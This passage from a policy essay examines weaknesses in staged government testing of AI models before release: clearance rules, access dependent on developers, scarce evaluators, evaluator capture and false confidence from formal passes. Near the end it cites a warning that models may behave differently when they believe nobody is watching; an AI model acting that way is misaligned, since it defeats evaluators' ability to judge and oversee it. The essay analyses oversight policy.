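Security clearances are harder to work around. AISI has argued that government testers can use national security information that private testers lack. But according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Britain's long and restrictive clearance procedures can keep experts who have not lived there long from sharing what they know in classified settings. A regulator could split the work so that only staff who handle secret tests need clearance. This would help within one country, but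 a foreign regulator might still have no access to the model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's access to models depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A country that needs another government's permission to test models can't promise its public that every model will be tested before release.

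There may not be enough evaluators to do this work. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. If five developers each embedded three teams of four people, they would need 60 experts before anyone had run a parallel test. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and letting small specialists work in groups. This should help over several years, but not in time for the next release.

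### Capture and false confidence

An embedded evaluator may gradually come to see problems the way the developer's staff do. Rotating evaluators, paying them from a common fund and making them wait before taking a job at the developer would all reduce this risk. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit body to supervise the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. These measures would help but not remove the risk, because the regulator and the supervisory body would probably recruit from the same small field. Random repeat tests by a team with no ongoing relationship with the developer are a useful extra check.

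The hardest objection to answer is that staged tests can create false confidence. Customers and politicians may treat a formal pass as proof that a model is safe, even if the testers found only that it behaved well under certain conditions. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. Adding more hold points would not solve this if the model behaved differently at each one than it does when it believes it is unobserved.

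A regulator can at least issue a narrower approval that lists the model version and uses it covers, the attacks the testers tried, the dangers nobody tested for and its expiry date. This would be harder to mistake for a guarantee, but few users would read it, and the developer might advertise only that the model had passed.
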